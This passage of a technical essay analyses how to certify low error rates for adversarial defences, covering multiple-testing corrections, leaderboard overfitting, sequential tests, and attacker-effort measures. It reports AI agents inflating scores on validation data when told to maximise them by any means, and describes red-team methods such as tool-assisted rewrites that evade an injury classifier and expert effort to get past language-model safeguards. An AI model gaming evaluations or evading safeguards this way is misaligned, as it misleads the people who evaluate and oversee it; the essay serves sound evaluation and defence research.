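The 5% chance of a false pass applies to one defence that the organisers test once. If 20 independent defences have error rates exactly at the 0.1% ceiling, all of them fail 36% of the time ($0.95^{20}$), so at least one passes 64% of the time. Someone who chose a defence before the test can still rely on the 5%, but someone who chose it because it passed cannot.

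### Dividing the 5% among submissions

The organisers can keep the chance of any false pass at 5% by dividing the 5% by the number of submissions, which is called the Bonferroni correction. With 20 submissions, each bad defence can have at most a 0.25% chance of passing. In the running example, with two errors permitted, this raises the test size from about 6,300 to about 10,100 answered inputs. The correction works even if the defences are similar or are tested on the same images.

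The cost grows slowly with the number of submissions. Under the perfect-score rule, each extra correct answer multiplies the chance of passing at the ceiling by 0.999, so 693 extra answers halve it. Doubling the number of submissions therefore costs 693 answers, whether the number goes from 10 to 20 or from 10,000 to 20,000. For $M$ submissions and an error ceiling $p$, the requirement is

$$n\ge\frac{\ln(M/0.05)}{-\ln(1-p)}$$

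| Submissions at the ceiling | Chance of a false pass, no correction | Answers needed, no errors permitted | Answers needed, two errors permitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 2,995 | 6,294 |
| 20 | 64% | 5,989 | about 10,120 |
| 100 | 99.4% | 7,598 | about 12,050 |
| 1,000 | almost 100% | 9,899 | about 14,720 |

With two permitted errors, a defence with a 0.01% error rate passes the longer test only 92% of the time, down from 97%. Permitting a third error and increasing the test to about 11,900 examples brings the pass rate back to 97%.

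Organisers who don't know how many submissions to expect can give the $j$-th one a share of $0.05/(j(j+1))$. These shares never add up to more than 5%, however many defences are submitted. Later entries face a stricter test, though. The 20th needs 9,032 correct answers under the perfect-score rule, compared with 5,989 if the organisers had known there would be 20.

### The best of many private tries

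Resubmitting an unchanged system also counts as a new attempt if its output is partly random. *Model Capability Dominates* (2026) describes an entry to the AIMO 3 mathematics contest that reached the target score of 42 in about 5.6% of runs. The entrant made 42 submissions, which would give such a system a 91% chance of reaching the target at least once.

The correction also needs the true number of tries, which submitters may not disclose. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, found that Meta had privately tested 27 variants on Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard based on users' votes, before releasing Llama 4. To see how much luck alone could change a score, the researchers submitted two identical copies of one of their own models. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models between them.

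LMArena, which runs the leaderboard, replied in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the two confidence intervals overlap, so the gap is ordinary noise. It also wrote that any provider may submit as many private variants as capacity allows. The first point is correct but doesn't answer the objection, because a provider that publishes only the best of many scores benefits from this noise. LMArena is now called Arena, and its rules, updated on 30 April 2026, require a provider to confirm that the model it releases is identical to the one it tested. That prevents a swap after the test, but the provider can still test many variants and release the one that got the highest score by luck.

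Outsiders can't see the number of private tries, so *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?* (Yang and Chen, 2026) calculates how many a published lead could withstand. That number depends on how similar the variants are, since near-copies tend to be lucky or unlucky together. In the paper's illustrative cases, 27 related variants inflate the best score as much as 5 to 19 independent ones would. Even before any correction for selection, 391 of 394 leads between neighbours on the Open LLM Leaderboard lacked statistical support, so hidden tries were often not the main problem.

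Estimating how similar the tries are would only slightly reduce the number of answers needed for a pass mark. If the 27 tries were again equivalent to 5 to 19 independent ones, a perfect score would require 4,603 to 5,938 answers, instead of the 6,289 required by the full correction for 27 tries.

### When submitters learn from their scores

The discussion so far has allowed for many submissions but assumed that nobody used the hidden test set to design them. *Rip van Winkle's Razor* (2021) contrasts an experimenter who designs all the models before testing any of them with one who sees each result before designing the next model. The second practice, adaptive reuse, can require a much larger correction.

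Suppose a team submits 20 defences and learns one of ten possible scores after each. Its second defence can then take ten forms, one for each possible first score, its third can take 100, and so on. Any of these might do well on the hidden images by luck, so a correction covering them all must divide the 5% by about $10^{19}$. A defence with a perfect score would then need about 46,800 correct answers to support the claim, instead of 5,989. Each further submission adds about 2,300, so the number needed now grows in proportion to the number of submissions.

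If the organisers report only "pass" or "fail" and the team stops at its first pass, the ordinary correction of dividing by 20 is still enough. The team submits a 20th defence only after 19 failures, so the hidden images have no influence on what that defence is. The same is true of every earlier submission, so there are only 20 candidates to correct for.

*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) shows how detailed scores let an attacker overfit the leaderboard in a two-class contest where participants submit lists of labels. The attacker submits many random lists, keeps those that get more than half the labels right, and takes their majority vote on each item. Each kept list agrees with the hidden labels slightly more often than chance, and the vote combines these small advantages. In a simulation, the attacker's score on the 4,000 labels used for the leaderboard kept improving, while its accuracy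 on 8,000 other labels stayed at chance. *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse* (2019) argues that having many classes makes such overfitting harder, but the bird-or-bicycle task has only two.

Teams in a robustness challenge submit models instead of labels, so they can exploit what they learn about the hidden images only by building a model that recognises them. In an online forum discussion of this risk in the 2018 challenge, one reader pointed out that even with a private eligibility set, a team might submit very many defences and learn enough about the hidden images to answer only those.

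Brown and colleagues had reserved the right to run further tests. If those tests used fresh images, they would catch such a defence, because it would abstain on nearly all of those images. Brown and colleagues also cited a 2015 news report about a Baidu team barred from another AI competition.

### Releasing less information

Blum and Hardt's remedy, the Ladder, shows a team a new score only if it beats the team's previous best by a set margin. Otherwise it repeats the old score, so the team learns nothing from small, lucky gains. Because scores run from 0 to 1, a team can improve by that margin only a limited number of times, which limits how many different score histories could lead to a given submission. The leaderboard's worst-case error then grows with the cube root of the logarithm of the number of submissions. Under the majority-vote attack, an ordinary leaderboard's error grows with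 the square root of the number of submissions.

A participant with several accounts can get more feedback from the same test set. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) finds that, ignoring logarithmic factors, the Ladder needs about $M/\epsilon^3$ examples to keep its error within $\epsilon$ when a participant has $M$ accounts. Even with one account, an error of 0.1 percentage points requires about a billion examples. The Ladder is therefore suitable for ranking models that differ by whole percentage points, but not for certifying that a rate is at most 0.1%.

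The reusable holdout, from *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015), adds random noise instead. Its Thresholdout algorithm compares a model's results on the training data and the hidden set. If the two roughly agree, it returns the training result, which reveals almost nothing about the hidden set. If they differ by more than a noisy threshold, it returns the hidden result with noise added and uses up part of a fixed budget. Once the budget runs out, it returns no more results. *The Generic Holdout* (2018) points out that the number of bad hypotheses the method can handle grows only with the square of the hidden set's size.

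Noise is a problem for a pass mark, however, because a single error can separate a pass from a fail. On 6,300 answered inputs, one error changes the error rate by only 0.016 percentage points.

One-bit feedback suits a pass mark better, and it may put participants at little disadvantage. In *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026) had AI agents develop models and told them after each try only whether it beat their best so far. These agents did at least as well as agents that saw full scores. The margin of error depends on the number of improvements. With 50 tries, there are about 14 million ways to reach a seventh improvement, and with 5,000 examples the margin rises from 2.4 percentage points at the first improvement to 4.7 at the seventh.

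Another safeguard is a second hidden test set that the organisers use only on defences that have passed the first. If only one defence reaches the second set, it has to meet only the ordinary pass mark, however many tries it took to pass the first. Kaggle, a company that hosts machine-learning contests, similarly bases final rankings on a part of the test data that it doesn't use for the public leaderboard.

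### How much overfitting leaderboards show

In practice, reuse has done less harm than the worst case suggests. *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019) compares models on the original ImageNet and CIFAR-10 test sets and on new ones collected in the same way. Accuracy was lower on the new sets, but each point gained on an old set corresponded to more than one point on the new one. If years of reuse had led researchers to overfit, later gains would have been smaller on the new sets. *Rip van Winkle's Razor* reports that a follow-up on about 100 Kaggle competitions, where the fresh data came from the same source as the old, also found little overfitting.

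The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) suggests two partial explanations. Many models make similar predictions, so testing them amounts to fewer separate tries. Researchers also tend to publish only clear improvements, and Blum and Hardt note that this is close to running the Ladder by hand.

In *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026) trained 36,000 models on five tasks. They chose training settings such as the learning rate either on separate validation data, as is standard, or on the test set itself. Choosing on the test set mildly inflated accuracy on every task, but rankings barely changed when every model was tuned that way.

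Small gains are less trustworthy. *Frame geometry, fascicle extrapolation and leaderboard overfitting in muscle ultrasound* (2026) describes a contest entry whose best corrections, out of about 20 tried, improved its public score by 0.00921 but worsened its private score by 0.00025. Across 65 comparisons, the public and private scores moved in the same direction only 69% of the time.

Deliberate exploitation can also inflate scores. When Bertran and colleagues gave their agents access to the validation data and told them to maximise the score by any means, 38 of 102 checkpoints scored over 10% better on those data than on held-out data.

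The reassuring results mostly come from benchmarks where models differ by whole percentage points. Inflation of 0.1 points would be hard to notice there, but in the running example it is as large as the ceiling.

### Why extending a test breaks the bound

Reuse can also happen within a single test. Suppose the organisers require a perfect score on 2,995 answered inputs, and a defence makes one error. They add 1,747 fresh inputs, and the defence gets all of them right. They then declare a pass because one error in 4,742 is a valid pass mark for a test planned at that size.

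Each pass mark alone gives a defence at the ceiling a 5% chance, but this defence had two opportunities. It passes the first test 5% of the time, and another 2.6% of the time it fails the first and passes the extended one, which makes 7.6% in all. The chance keeps rising if the organisers extend the test after every failure:

| Organisers give up after | Errors permitted at that size | Chance that a defence at the ceiling has passed |
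|---|---|---|
| 2,995 answers | 0 | 5.0% |
| 4,742 | 1 | 7.6% |
| 6,294 | 2 | 9.4% |
| 7,752 | 3 | 10.8% |
| 10,511 | 5 | 12.8% |

Organisers who compute the exact bound after every answer, and stop as soon as it reaches 0.1%, get the same probabilities. If they kept testing indefinitely, even a defence at the ceiling would eventually pass. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (Zhou, Vossler and colleagues, 2026) gives the general result that continuously checking an ordinary p-value is certain to produce a false rejection eventually. *When Should an AI Workflow Release?* (2026) calls repeated checking the sequential version of "p-hacking", which means trying analyses until one looks significant.

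Organisers can safely stop testing as soon as a defence has failed. If a defence can make at most two errors in 6,300 and still pass, they can stop at the third error, since no later answer could change the result.

### A test that can stop at any time

A sequential test lets the organisers check the result after every answer. It compares a bad error rate, here 0.1%, with a good one, here 0.01%. After $n$ answered inputs with $k$ errors, the likelihood ratio in favour of the good rate is

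$$R_n=\left(\frac{0.9999}{0.999}\right)^{n-k}\left(\frac{0.0001}{0.001}\right)^{k}$$

The ratio starts at 1. Each correct answer raises it by about 0.09%, and each error divides it by ten. The defence passes when the ratio reaches 20, which is 1 divided by the permitted 5%. This takes 3,327 correct answers if there are no errors, and each error adds about 2,560 to the number needed.

| Errors so far | Answers needed to pass, sequential test | Chance that a 0.01% defence has passed by then | Answers needed, test size fixed in advance |
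|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3,327 | 72% | 2,995 |
| 1 | 5,885 | 90% | 4,742 |
| 2 | 8,443 | 96% | 6,294 |
| 3 | 11,001 | 98% | 7,752 |

For any given number of errors, the sequential test needs more answers than a fixed-size test, but it can stop early when a defence does well. A defence with a 0.01% error rate passes after about 4,470 answers on average, compared with 6,300 for the fixed-size test.

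To see why the organisers may stop whenever they like, treat the ratio as a gambler's money. The gambler starts with 1 and bets that the defence is good. If the true error rate is 0.1%, the next answer is correct with probability 0.999 and wrong with probability 0.001, so it multiplies the money on average by

$$0.999\times\frac{0.9999}{0.999}+0.001\times\frac{0.0001}{0.001}=0.9999+0.0001=1$$

The game is fair, and no stopping rule can make a fair game profitable on average. A gambler who starts with 1 and stops on reaching 20 therefore has at most a 1 in 20 chance of getting there, because a higher chance would bring the average above 1. This result is called Ville's inequality. If the true error rate is above 0.1%, the game loses money on average and the chance of reaching 20 is even smaller.

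Brannath and Fischer (2026) note in *Anytime-valid testing with e-values and confirmatory adaptive designs* that this is Abraham Wald's sequential test without the lower limit at which testers give up. If the organisers run out of images when the ratio is 12, they can report 12 and continue from there when they find more images.

The guarantee holds even if the good rate is wrong, though a poor choice makes the test slower. With a good rate of 0.05%, a perfect run needs more answers (5,987), but each error adds only about 1,390. With a good rate of zero, the test becomes the perfect-score rule. Organisers who are unsure which rate to use can average the ratios for several, since a mixture of fair games is also fair.

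Abstentions leave the ratio unchanged, so the organisers don't need to know in advance how many inputs a defence will answer, although they still have to check its coverage separately. Each trial needs a fresh random example, so rerunning the same images doesn't count as continuing the test.

### Sequential tests in model evaluation

Researchers have begun to use such tests on AI systems. Zhou and colleagues use likelihood ratios in audits where the auditor picks the next kind of input after seeing earlier results, and they sometimes reach a conclusion after 20 observations. But certifying that a system's failure rate is at most 0.1% takes at least 2,995 answers, even if none of them is a failure.

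*agent-risk* (2026) uses a sequential test to certify that a changed AI agent's rate of harm is below a limit. The bound on false certification holds even if episodes aren't independent, as long as a bad agent's chance of harm in each episode, given everything that happened before, is at least the limit.

Other work concerns accuracy and rankings. *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Hsu and Shekhar, 2026) computes intervals that stay valid after every question and uses earlier models' results to choose the next one, though choosing questions at random sometimes worked better. *Anytime-Valid LLM Leaderboards via Benchmark-weighted and Block-Factorized e-Processes* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) limits the chance of any false claim across all pairs of models and all updates of a leaderboard. On GSM8K, its method settled 41 of 45 comparisons between ten models after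 two complete runs, 67% fewer than the best competing method needed. The method's claims cover only the questions in the benchmark, because the repeated runs measure randomness in the models' answers, not in the choice of questions.

A sequential test still needs a correction for the number of submissions. If a team changes its defence after an error, the new version starts again at a ratio of 1 and counts as another try. *Certified Corruption Budgets* (Khosravi and Huo, 2026) shows that the penalty for publishing the best of many private variants again grows only with the logarithm of their number. With 20 versions, the ratio has to reach 400 instead of 20, which takes 6,654 correct answers in a row.

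## What a fixed set cannot show about an attacker who searches

All the corrections so far concern the average error rate over a population of inputs, which is the rate at which someone drawing inputs at random would meet errors. An attacker can instead start from an input the defence gets right, see how small changes affect the defence's scores, keep the changes that help and repeat. The error count from a random sample doesn't measure how soon this search succeeds, because that depends on where the errors lie and whether following the scores leads to them.

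### No errors in 20 million points

Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, studied the difference between a fixed test set and an attacker who searches, using an artificial task. Each input is a point in 500-dimensional space, represented by a list of 500 numbers. Half the points lie on a sphere of radius 1 and half on a sphere of radius 1.3 with the same centre, and the model has to tell which sphere a point is on. The distance from the centre determines the correct label, so no label is wrong or ambiguous, and a computer can generate as many test points as needed.

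They trained a network with two hidden layers on 50 million random points and tested it on 10 million new points from each sphere. It made no errors. The exact 95% upper bound on its error rate is about one in 6.7 million, over 6,000 times lower than the running example's ceiling of 0.1%.

They then searched with an attack that starts at a random point and takes small steps in the direction that most increases the network's loss, a measure of how wrong its output is. After each step, the attack moves the point back onto its original sphere, so every point it visits has the same correct label and belongs to the population that the random test sampled.

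The search found errors on the inner sphere at an average distance of 0.18 from its starting points. When Gilmer and colleagues drew 10,000 random points on that sphere, the closest two were 1.25 apart. The average distance from a starting point to the error found was therefore about one-seventh of the smallest distance between those random points.

A simpler network in the same paper shows how errors can be so close and so rare. After a rotation of the input, it computes a weighted sum of the squares of the 500 coordinates and answers "outer sphere" if

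$$\sum_{i=1}^{500}\alpha_i z_i^2>1$$

The network classifies every point correctly if every weight $\alpha_i$ is between $1/1.3^2$, or about 0.59, and 1. If one weight is 1.2, the point on the inner sphere that lies along that axis gets a sum of 1.2 and the wrong label. But a random point's length is spread over all 500 coordinates, so its sum is close to the average of the weights, and weights that are too high cancel weights that are too low.

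A network trained on a million points had 325 of its 500 weights outside the correct range. It still made no errors on 20 million random points, and Gilmer and colleagues estimate its error rate at about $10^{-20}$. With unlimited training data, the same kind of network learned 500 correct weights and had no errors. No feasible random test could tell these two networks apart, although only the first has adversarial examples.

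### How far away an error can be

Gilmer and colleagues also proved a limit that applies to any model on this task. If the error rate on the inner sphere is $p$ and there are $n$ dimensions, the average distance $d$ from a random point to the nearest error satisfies

$$d\le O\!\left(\frac{\Phi^{-1}(1-p)}{\sqrt n}\right)$$

Here $\Phi^{-1}(1-p)$ is the number of standard deviations above the mean that a normal variable exceeds with probability $p$. It is 3.09 for an error rate of 0.1%. The $O$ allows for a constant factor, which is close to 1 in their calculations.

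The proof uses an older theorem in geometry, which shows that errors with a given total area are farthest from everything else when they form one round cap. In three dimensions, a cap with 1% of the surface extends only about 11 degrees from its pole, so most of the sphere is far from it. In 500 dimensions, almost all of the surface lies close to the equator, because a single coordinate of a random point has a standard deviation of only $1/\sqrt{500}$, or 0.045. A cap with 1% of the surface must then extend to within about 6 degrees of the equator, which puts it close to nearly every random point. Errors in any other arrangement are even closer on average.

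The table applies the formula with a constant of 1. Its last column gives the number of correct answers, with no errors, that would support each error rate at 95% confidence.

| Error rate on the inner sphere | Greatest average distance to an error | Correct answers needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.10 | 299 |
| 0.1% | 0.14 | 2,995 |
| One in a million | 0.21 | about 3 million |
| One in a billion | 0.27 | about 3 billion |

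The last row requires a million times as many test examples as the second row, and the distance to the nearest error is at best about twice as large.

Sixty trained networks of three designs came close to this limit whenever their error rates were high enough to measure. Their errors were about as far away as the geometry allows, so rearranging them would hardly have improved robustness. On this task, a model can become much more robust only by making far fewer errors.

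The theorem shows that errors are nearby, but not that an attacker will find them. In fewer than 100 dimensions, Gilmer and colleagues found no errors in the fully trained networks, but their search does not prove that there were none.

### Why images can behave differently

The theorem depends on the shape of the data, and images do not form a sphere. A sphere is equally wide in every direction, but the handwritten digits in MNIST vary a lot in a few directions and very little in most. Gilmer and colleagues showed how much this matters by inventing two sets of errors, each by slicing off one end of the data, and comparing them with the errors of real networks.

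| Where the errors come from | Error rate | Average distance to an error |
|---|---|---|
| Invented, slice across the widest direction | 1% | 6.59 |
| Invented, slice across a narrow direction | 0.01% | 0.084 |
| Ordinary trained network | 0.7% | 1.3 |
| Network trained on adversarial examples | 1.4% | 5.0 |

The invented set with a hundredth of the errors is almost 80 times closer to a typical image. Of the two real networks, the one with twice the error rate has errors nearly four times as far away, so ranking them by their errors on random digits would favor the one that is easier to fool with small changes. Gilmer and colleagues expect the true distance for the last network to be somewhat below 5.0, since attacks do not always find the nearest error. On images, then, errors can be either close or far away when the error rate is low.

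In *When adversarial examples are excusable*, Kindermans and Staats (2022) used a task that people can also do. A program draws a random curve in a picture of 60 by 60 pixels, and the model predicts whether the curve crosses itself. Because the program draws the curve, it can recompute the correct label after any change to the curve. A network trained on 66 million pictures was 98.75% accurate on new ones.

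A search that could change any pixel, as long as the total change was very hard to see, reduced accuracy to 12.86%. Kindermans and Staats then let the search change only the curve's parameters, so every picture was one the program could have drawn. The most effective version of this attack reduced accuracy only to 94.8%, and most of the remaining errors were on curves that people also find hard to judge.

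The searches succeeded for different reasons on the two tasks. On the spheres, the errors were in the population that the random test sampled, but were too rare to appear in the sample. On the curves, most of the errors were in pictures that the program never draws, so a random test on the program's pictures would miss them however large it was. An attacker who may submit any clear picture of a bird or a bicycle can look for both kinds of error.

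Kindermans and Staats see reason for some optimism in their results. When they added random noise to the training pictures, accuracy under the same pixel attack rose from 12.86% to 92.84%. They do not expect this to scale indefinitely, because larger pictures need more data to cover the space around each one. At 120 by 120 pixels, a network trained without noise was more accurate on ordinary pictures (99.59%) but more vulnerable to pixel changes.

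### Defences that only stop the listed attacks

The attacks in the bird-or-bicycle warm-up searched for errors using fixed procedures, and a defence can defeat such a procedure without correcting any of the errors. Brown and colleagues showed this with a defence of a few lines, which stopped both pixel attacks by disrupting the information that guided them but left the classifier no more robust than before. The same method does not work against the spatial attack, because its grid search does not need that kind of information.

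A confidence bound for such a defence would still be correct, because those attacks do fail against it, but it would not apply to an attacker who notices why they fail. A team can get this result by accidentally overfitting to the fixed attacks. More recent evidence on language models supports this. Kaur describes a gap between success rates for familiar and new attacks once models do well on a benchmark.

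### Two misses in 100,000 snippets

Ziegler and colleagues at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, tested their classifiers for detecting injuries in stories both by counting errors and by searching for them. The classifiers screened a language model's continuations of three-sentence excerpts from fan fiction. They blocked everything they scored above a very strict threshold of about 0.2%, including roughly a quarter of the harmless snippets. People who compared the filtered stories with unfiltered ones still liked them almost equally well.

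The study compared four classifiers, each trained on 166,210 labelled snippets. The baseline was trained only on ordinary snippets. For the other three, the researchers replaced some of these with adversarial examples. The second classifier's training set included examples that contractors wrote by hand. The third's also included automatic paraphrases of those examples, and the fourth's added rewrites that contractors made with a tool. The tool highlighted the words that most affected the classifier's score and suggested replacements.

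For the random test, contractors labelled 100,033 new snippets twice each, with a third label to settle disagreements. They found injuries in 2,447.

| Classifier | Injurious snippets missed | Harmless snippets blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 2 of 2,447 | 25.5% |
| With handwritten examples | 3 of 2,447 | 27.0% |
| With paraphrases too | 2 of 2,447 | 27.8% |
| With tool-assisted rewrites too | 2 of 2,447 | 24.5% |

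These counts are too small to rank the classifiers. The 95% upper bound on the miss rate is 0.26% after two misses and 0.32% after three. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the miss rate from 0.08% to 0.04%, the researchers would have needed between about 15,000 and 46,000 injurious snippets, depending on how much the classifiers' errors overlapped. Since only 2.4% of the snippets were injurious, they would have had to label between about 600,000 and 1.9 million snippets in total.

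Ziegler and colleagues also measured how long contractors took to write an injurious snippet that a classifier let through. The table gives the average time in minutes, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

| | Baseline | Final classifier |
|---|---|---|
| With the tool | 13 (12 to 14) | 26 (24 to 29) |
| Without the tool | 20 (16 to 24) | 44 (31 to 67) |

The final classifier took about twice as long to fool either way, and the intervals for the two classifiers do not overlap. In the main round of tool-assisted attacks, the researchers randomly assigned each contractor a classifier for the day without revealing which one, and other contractors checked that the snippets described injuries.

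Searching gave a clearer answer than random sampling because it produced far more failures. The contractors' final set of rewrites contained 1,584 snippets, about 1,330 of them injurious, whereas the random test produced nine misses across all four classifiers.

The two measurements also give very different impressions of the final classifier. In the random test, it missed an injury in about one snippet in 50,000, but someone who set out to find such a snippet needed 26 minutes.

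A fixed set of old attacks would have been misleading here too. The final classifier resisted the rewrites that contractors had used against earlier classifiers, so it would have scored well on a benchmark made from those rewrites. When contractors attacked the final classifier, they still found failures. Most of these also fooled the earlier classifiers, which suggests that the weaknesses were not new.

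The doubling is evidence about these contractors and this kind of attack. The final classifier had trained on similar rewrites, so it may have partly learned to recognise their style. Many of the contractors' examples were borderline, especially those found against the later classifiers. Researchers on the team who used the same tool found failures with more direct injuries, partly because they searched differently.

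### What 90 unbroken days would support

If better defences take longer to break, organisers could base the pass mark on effort. The 2018 contest would have done roughly this by giving its prize to the first defence that stayed unbroken for 90 days.

Time is a poor unit for measuring how well a system resists attack. In *Towards Operational Measures of Computer Security*, Littlewood, Brocklehurst and colleagues (1993) compare security with reliability, which engineers usually measure in failures per unit of time. That suits a machine that can fail whenever it is running, but a system that nobody attacks can go without a deliberate breach indefinitely, whatever its weaknesses. Littlewood and colleagues therefore propose replacing time with the attacker's effort, so that security could be expressed as the average effort to the next breach, or as the probability that a system withstands an attack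 of a given effort.

There is no ready-made unit for an attacker's effort. It would have to reflect money, time, experience and ability, and include preparation that the system's owner never sees, such as practising on a different system. Time alone would not be enough, because some attacks take hardly any. The chance that a bribe succeeds, for example, depends on its size.

Even under generous assumptions, 90 days is a modest result. Suppose attackers keep up a steady effort and breaks occur at random at a constant rate, once every $m$ days on average. The chance of no break in $T$ days is then

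$$e^{-T/m}$$

Setting this to 0.05 gives $m\approx T/3$, which is the rule of three again. If a defence survives 90 days, we can conclude with 95% confidence only that it would last at least about 30 days on average against the same level of attack. By the same formula, showing that a defence takes at least 100 hours of skilled work to break on average requires about 300 hours of skilled work without a break.

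The contest would not have recorded the hours attackers spent. If 20 teams had tried for a week and then lost interest, the scoreboard would have shown the same 90 days as if they had worked throughout. The number of submitted images would also have been a poor measure of effort, because attackers had the full model and could test millions of images privately, then submit only one that worked.

### The campaign as a single trial

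The formula also assumes that each hour of searching is equally likely to succeed, whatever came before, but attackers learn as they go and can run out of ideas. Kaur's rule of counting a whole adaptive campaign as one trial avoids this assumption.

The value of a campaign that finds nothing then depends on two probabilities. Let $q_1$ be the chance that such a campaign breaks a weak defence and $q_0$ the chance that it breaks a strong one. If $n$ independent campaigns all fail, the odds that the defence is weak are multiplied by

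$$\left(\frac{1-q_1}{1-q_0}\right)^n$$

The table shows the effect for someone who initially thinks the defence is equally likely to be weak or strong. The rates are invented, and all but those in the last row come from Kaur.

| Breaks a weak defence | Breaks a strong defence | Failed campaigns | Probability that the defence is weak |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10% | 1 | 10% |
| 90% | 10% | 2 | 1.2% |
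| 90% | 85% | 1 | 40% |
| 90% | 85% | 5 | 12% |
| 90% | 90% | any number | 50% |
| 10% | 1% | 1 | 48% |

One failed campaign of the kind in the top row provides strong evidence. Kaur calculates that a benchmark would need about 4,400 prompts without a model failure to provide as much evidence that the model's failure rate is 0.05% rather than 0.1%. But a failed campaign provides little evidence if the attackers break nearly every defence, because they were almost as likely to break a strong defence as a weak one. It also provides little evidence if they break almost none, as the last row shows. The attackers' success rate against weak defences is therefore not enough to determine how much evidence a campaign provides.

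These probabilities also give the chances of a false pass and a false fail. Suppose a campaign breaks a weak defence 90% of the time and a strong one 10% of the time. If a defence has to survive two independent campaigns to pass, a weak defence passes 1% of the time and a strong one passes 81% of the time.

Organisers have to measure $q_1$, and Kaur recommends doing so with a positive control, a model known to have the weakness. In a robustness challenge, the organisers could include some breakable defences among the real entries without telling the attackers. Ten of these would give only a rough estimate. If the attackers broke nine, the 95% lower bound on $q_1$ would be 61%. If $q_1$ were that low, the organisers would need four failed campaigns to keep the chance of a false pass below 5%, compared with two if $q_1$ were 90%.

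Measuring $q_0$ is harder, because organisers would need defences they already know to be strong. Kaur suggests using an upper limit on $q_0$ instead, which gives a cautious estimate of how much evidence a failed campaign provides.

Under Kaur's rule, campaigns that share information do not count as separate trials. The organisers of the 2018 contest planned to publish each week's attacks for everyone to study, so the contest's 90 days would have been closer to one large trial than to dozens of small ones.

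### When every system breaks

If attackers eventually break every defence, their success rate cannot distinguish a weak defence from a strong one, but the time they take can. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests the safeguards of language models, has found weaknesses in every system it has tested. But AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, reports a 40-fold difference in the expert effort needed to get past the safeguards of two models released six months apart. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* describes this as an increase from minutes to several hours.

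AISI's 40-fold figure compares the time an expert took on two models for one category of request, biological misuse. The effort needed has grown only for certain models and categories, so the figure does not apply to other kinds of request or to other attackers.

### Skill and incentives

A long-standing objection to tests that rely on attackers' effort is that nobody knows who was trying. In *The Fallacy of Cracking Contests*, the cryptographer Bruce Schneier (1998) raised it about companies that offered prizes to anyone who could break their products. He argued that surviving such a contest is not evidence of security, because the rules are usually unfair, nobody controls the analysis and the prizes rarely attract good analysts.

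His example of unfair rules is FEAL, an encryption method from the 1980s. Its designers published an encrypted file and offered a prize for recovering the text. Nobody won, but cryptographers later broke the method repeatedly by other means. The 2018 contest largely avoided this problem by giving attackers the complete model and letting them use any clear image.

It did less about the lack of control. Schneier asks whether ten people who each spend 100 hours on a contest have done 1,000 hours of analysis, or whether they all tried the same things. They also may not have been competent. A positive control would partly address this by showing whether the participants can break something breakable.

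At $125 an hour, Schneier's 1998 rate for a competent analyst, a $10,000 prize pays for 80 hours of work. He considers that too little even to read through the code of a typical product. The analyst may also find nothing, or lose the prize to someone faster. Someone who does find a weakness may prefer to keep it secret, which Schneier compares to a burglar who gets into a house, looks around and decides to come back when there is something more valuable to steal.

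Schneier makes an exception for contests on problems that researchers already want to solve, such as the RSA challenges to factor large numbers. Adversarial examples were a popular research topic in 2018, so the bird-or-bicycle contest might have attracted skilled attackers even with a modest prize. Schneier bases his trust in a system on how much effort has gone into analyzing it, but he objects to assuming that a contest produced that effort.

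Organisers can deal with part of the objection by paying attackers by the hour and recording who they are, what tools they use and how long they work, but the result will still depend on the tools. In Ziegler and colleagues' study, the rewriting tool cut the time to find a failure by 35% for the baseline classifier and 41% for the final one. With a pass mark of 30 minutes, the final classifier would have passed against contractors without the tool and failed against contractors who had it. The ratio between the two classifiers' times changed much less, from 2.2 without the tool to 2.0 with it, so measured effort is more reliable for comparing two defences than for judging whether either is hard enough to break.

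## When the required error rate is too low to count

A system that attackers can try thousands of times may need an error rate of about one in a million. The zero-error formula then requires 2,995,731 answered inputs without a mistake. At 80% coverage, the organisers would have to prepare about 3.7 million altered photographs. With three judges per photograph, they would need 11 million judgements.

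The labels would also have to be almost perfect. For an infallible defence to pass this test 95% of the time, fewer than one label in 58 million could be wrong. To confirm that from a random sample, reviewers would have to recheck about 175 million labels, more than the set contains, and find no mistakes.

Counting failures can support much lower error rates when the model is small and a program can check the answers. Webb, Rainforth and colleagues (2018), in *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness*, ran a tiny collision-detection network on 10 billion random inputs in about three minutes. If none of those inputs caused a failure, the result would support an upper limit of about three failures in 10 billion. Language models are far slower, and Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, calculate that estimating an error rate of one in 100,000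 with a standard error of a tenth of that rate takes 10 million trials. Kaur argues that when a harm is too rare for any feasible benchmark to measure, people should rely on other kinds of evidence instead of asking for larger benchmarks.

### Precedents in aviation and driving

*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) addresses this problem for software that may fail at most about once in a billion hours. By the rule of three, confirming that rate with 95% confidence takes three billion hours without a failure, or about 342 years of continuous running on 1,000 computers.

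Combining several independently written programs may lower the error rate, but it does not reduce the number of trials needed to verify that rate. Suppose two defences each err on 0.1% of inputs and the system answers only when they agree. The system can then give a wrong answer only when both are wrong, which would happen once in a million inputs if their errors were independent. Butler and Finelli point out, however, that experiments cannot justify the independence assumption at such low rates. Checking it directly would require counting joint failures, which takes as many trials as testing the combined system.

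Littlewood and Strigini (1993) argue in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* that if a program has run for some time without failing, and the analyst starts with no useful knowledge of its failure rate, it has only about an even chance of running that long again without failing. Combining test results with other evidence, such as good engineering practice, helps, but they do not think it helps enough to show that a system meets an extremely low failure-rate requirement.

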